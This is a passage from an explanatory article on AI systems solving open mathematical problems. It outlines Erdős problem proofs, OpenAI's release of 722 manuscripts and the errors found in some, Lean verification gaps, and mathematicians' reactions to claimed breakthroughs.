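| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums can be more tightly packed than Erdős thought | Matrices built for the purpose | Yes, in outline |
| 74 | Networks that are very nearly two-colourable never need more than three colours | Elementary, one small step at a time | Yes, in outline |
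| 126 | The sums of pairs from n numbers involve at least about √n different primes | Elementary, in three different versions | Yes, the proofs are fairly short |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Counting the same thing in two ways | Yes, easily |
| 571 | A certain kind of growth can have any fractional exponent from 1 up to 2 | Hard to relate to earlier work | Not properly yet |

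Problem 548 shows how simple a missed argument can be. A tree here is a set of points joined by lines without any closed loops. With four points there are only two, a chain and a star. For these, the conjecture claims that any network with more lines than points contains both. For a tree with k points, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Take a network with n points and m lines. Count all the ways to put the points in order and then mark a later point that is joined to the first one. There are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways, where (n − 1)! is the number of orders for the other points.
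2. Suppose the network does not contain the tree. Then one can show, building the tree up point by point, that there are at most (k − 2)n! ways.
3. So 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!, which means that m is at most (k − 2)n/2. With k = 4, the network has no more lines than points.

Erdős and Vera Sós posed this problem in 1962. Counting one thing in two ways is a standard technique, but the choice of what to count was new. The program replaced the question of whether a tree fits into a network with a question about orderings. This change of representation is modest, and any mathematics student can learn it.

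Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is closely related to place value. All sixteen subsets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 have different sums, which is why every number has only one binary form. The subsets of 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have different sums, and the largest member of that set is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is a half for 1, 2, 4, 8 and seven sixteenths for 3, 5, 6, 7, and the lowest anyone had reached with larger sets was about 0.22. Astra's proof shows that large enough sets can bring it below any positive fraction.

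The clearest change of representation here came from a person, after the proof. While trying to understand it, Bloom rewrote the proof using lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural than the program's matrices.

Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged known work. Their test also covers only problem solving and gives no credit for asking a good question, which some mathematicians consider the harder part of research.

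### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, from a model it had not released. It claims complete solutions for 63 per cent of the problems and special cases for another 27 per cent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calculates that this much computing might cost between 100 and 1,000 dollars. It adds that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI has published results on roughly 9 per cent of them.

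It is uncertain how many of these are correct. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement entered, but that statement must also match the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

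Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The most famous claims have the least support. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast methods can approximate hard problems, and a result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians have not confirmed these claims and that the advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them.

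Bloom's 68 problems offer a fairer measure, because he chose them before anyone knew which would be solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 had been solved by 29 October, many through OpenAI's release. Human mathematicians had worked on most of those 17 for decades, so human results on them had fallen well short of what was possible. Neither people nor programs had solved the other 51.

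### The claims of late October and November

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes them as a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles, is mathematically sound. The company published the first two for experts to examine. The third is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists is withholding it until they are convinced it is correct.

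The second claim directly concerns the limits that complexity theory is supposed to set. The hypothesis is that for the problem Håstad studied, in which each condition involves three yes-or-no choices, the number of steps needed to solve the worst cases exactly grows exponentially with the number of choices. Most specialists believed it, and many other results about hard problems assume it. If the disproof holds up, this will be another limit that people had believed in but not proved. The problem could still be hard, because growth slightly slower than exponential is enough to refute the hypothesis, and a method with such growth could be as useless in practice as the best theoretical method for multiplication.

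The largest and least certain claim came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained with the company's model Claude. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, adds that researchers have since verified the proof. The summary takes this from another newspaper and names none of the researchers, so it is weak evidence that the best-known open problem in mathematics has been solved.

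### Search, known methods and new representations

OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of its October results, so outsiders have to guess from the finished proofs how the model reached most of them.

Search clearly matters a lot. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts but problems 548 and 571 in only one attempt out of three, and spending more money produced more solutions. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Leech and colleagues refer to swarms of 10,000 copies of a model, and Mint reports 88 hours of work followed by 17 hours of formalising and checking. TechSpot reports that groups of agents followed different lines of reasoning while OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas between groups.

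Earlier human work matters too. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas on Navier–Stokes, which the company denies. OpenAI's August announcement of *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a result about infinite groups. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio pointed to two recent human-written papers that had already made crucial progress on it. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calls even the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built.

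The results are still real. Cardano's proof also combined older geometry with a rule he got from Tartaglia. But nobody has yet pointed to a notation or general method from these programs that mathematicians have adopted, as they did Viète's letters. The closest cases are small, such as the orderings in problem 548 or AlphaEvolve's method that removes one multiplication out of 49. It may be too early to expect more, since most of the proofs have been public for only a few weeks.

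### Reading the proofs

Several mathematicians had trouble with the October manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the ones he looked at were better than others at citing earlier work. In an article also published as Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, could not understand the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have binned it.

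Poor writing explains some of this, and OpenAI has promised clearer exposition. A hard-to-read paper doesn't show that its idea is beyond human understanding. The solution to Problem 548, which was open for 64 years, can be outlined in three lines.

A group led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the paper and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof and found that they do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean version contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two separate proofs. Mathematicians could therefore have good reason to believe the theorem while studying an argument that no computer has checked.

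People can also use a result before they understand it, as astronomers used Briggs's logarithms without repeating the square roots he took to calculate them. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had removed technical difficulties from his own work. He also said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.
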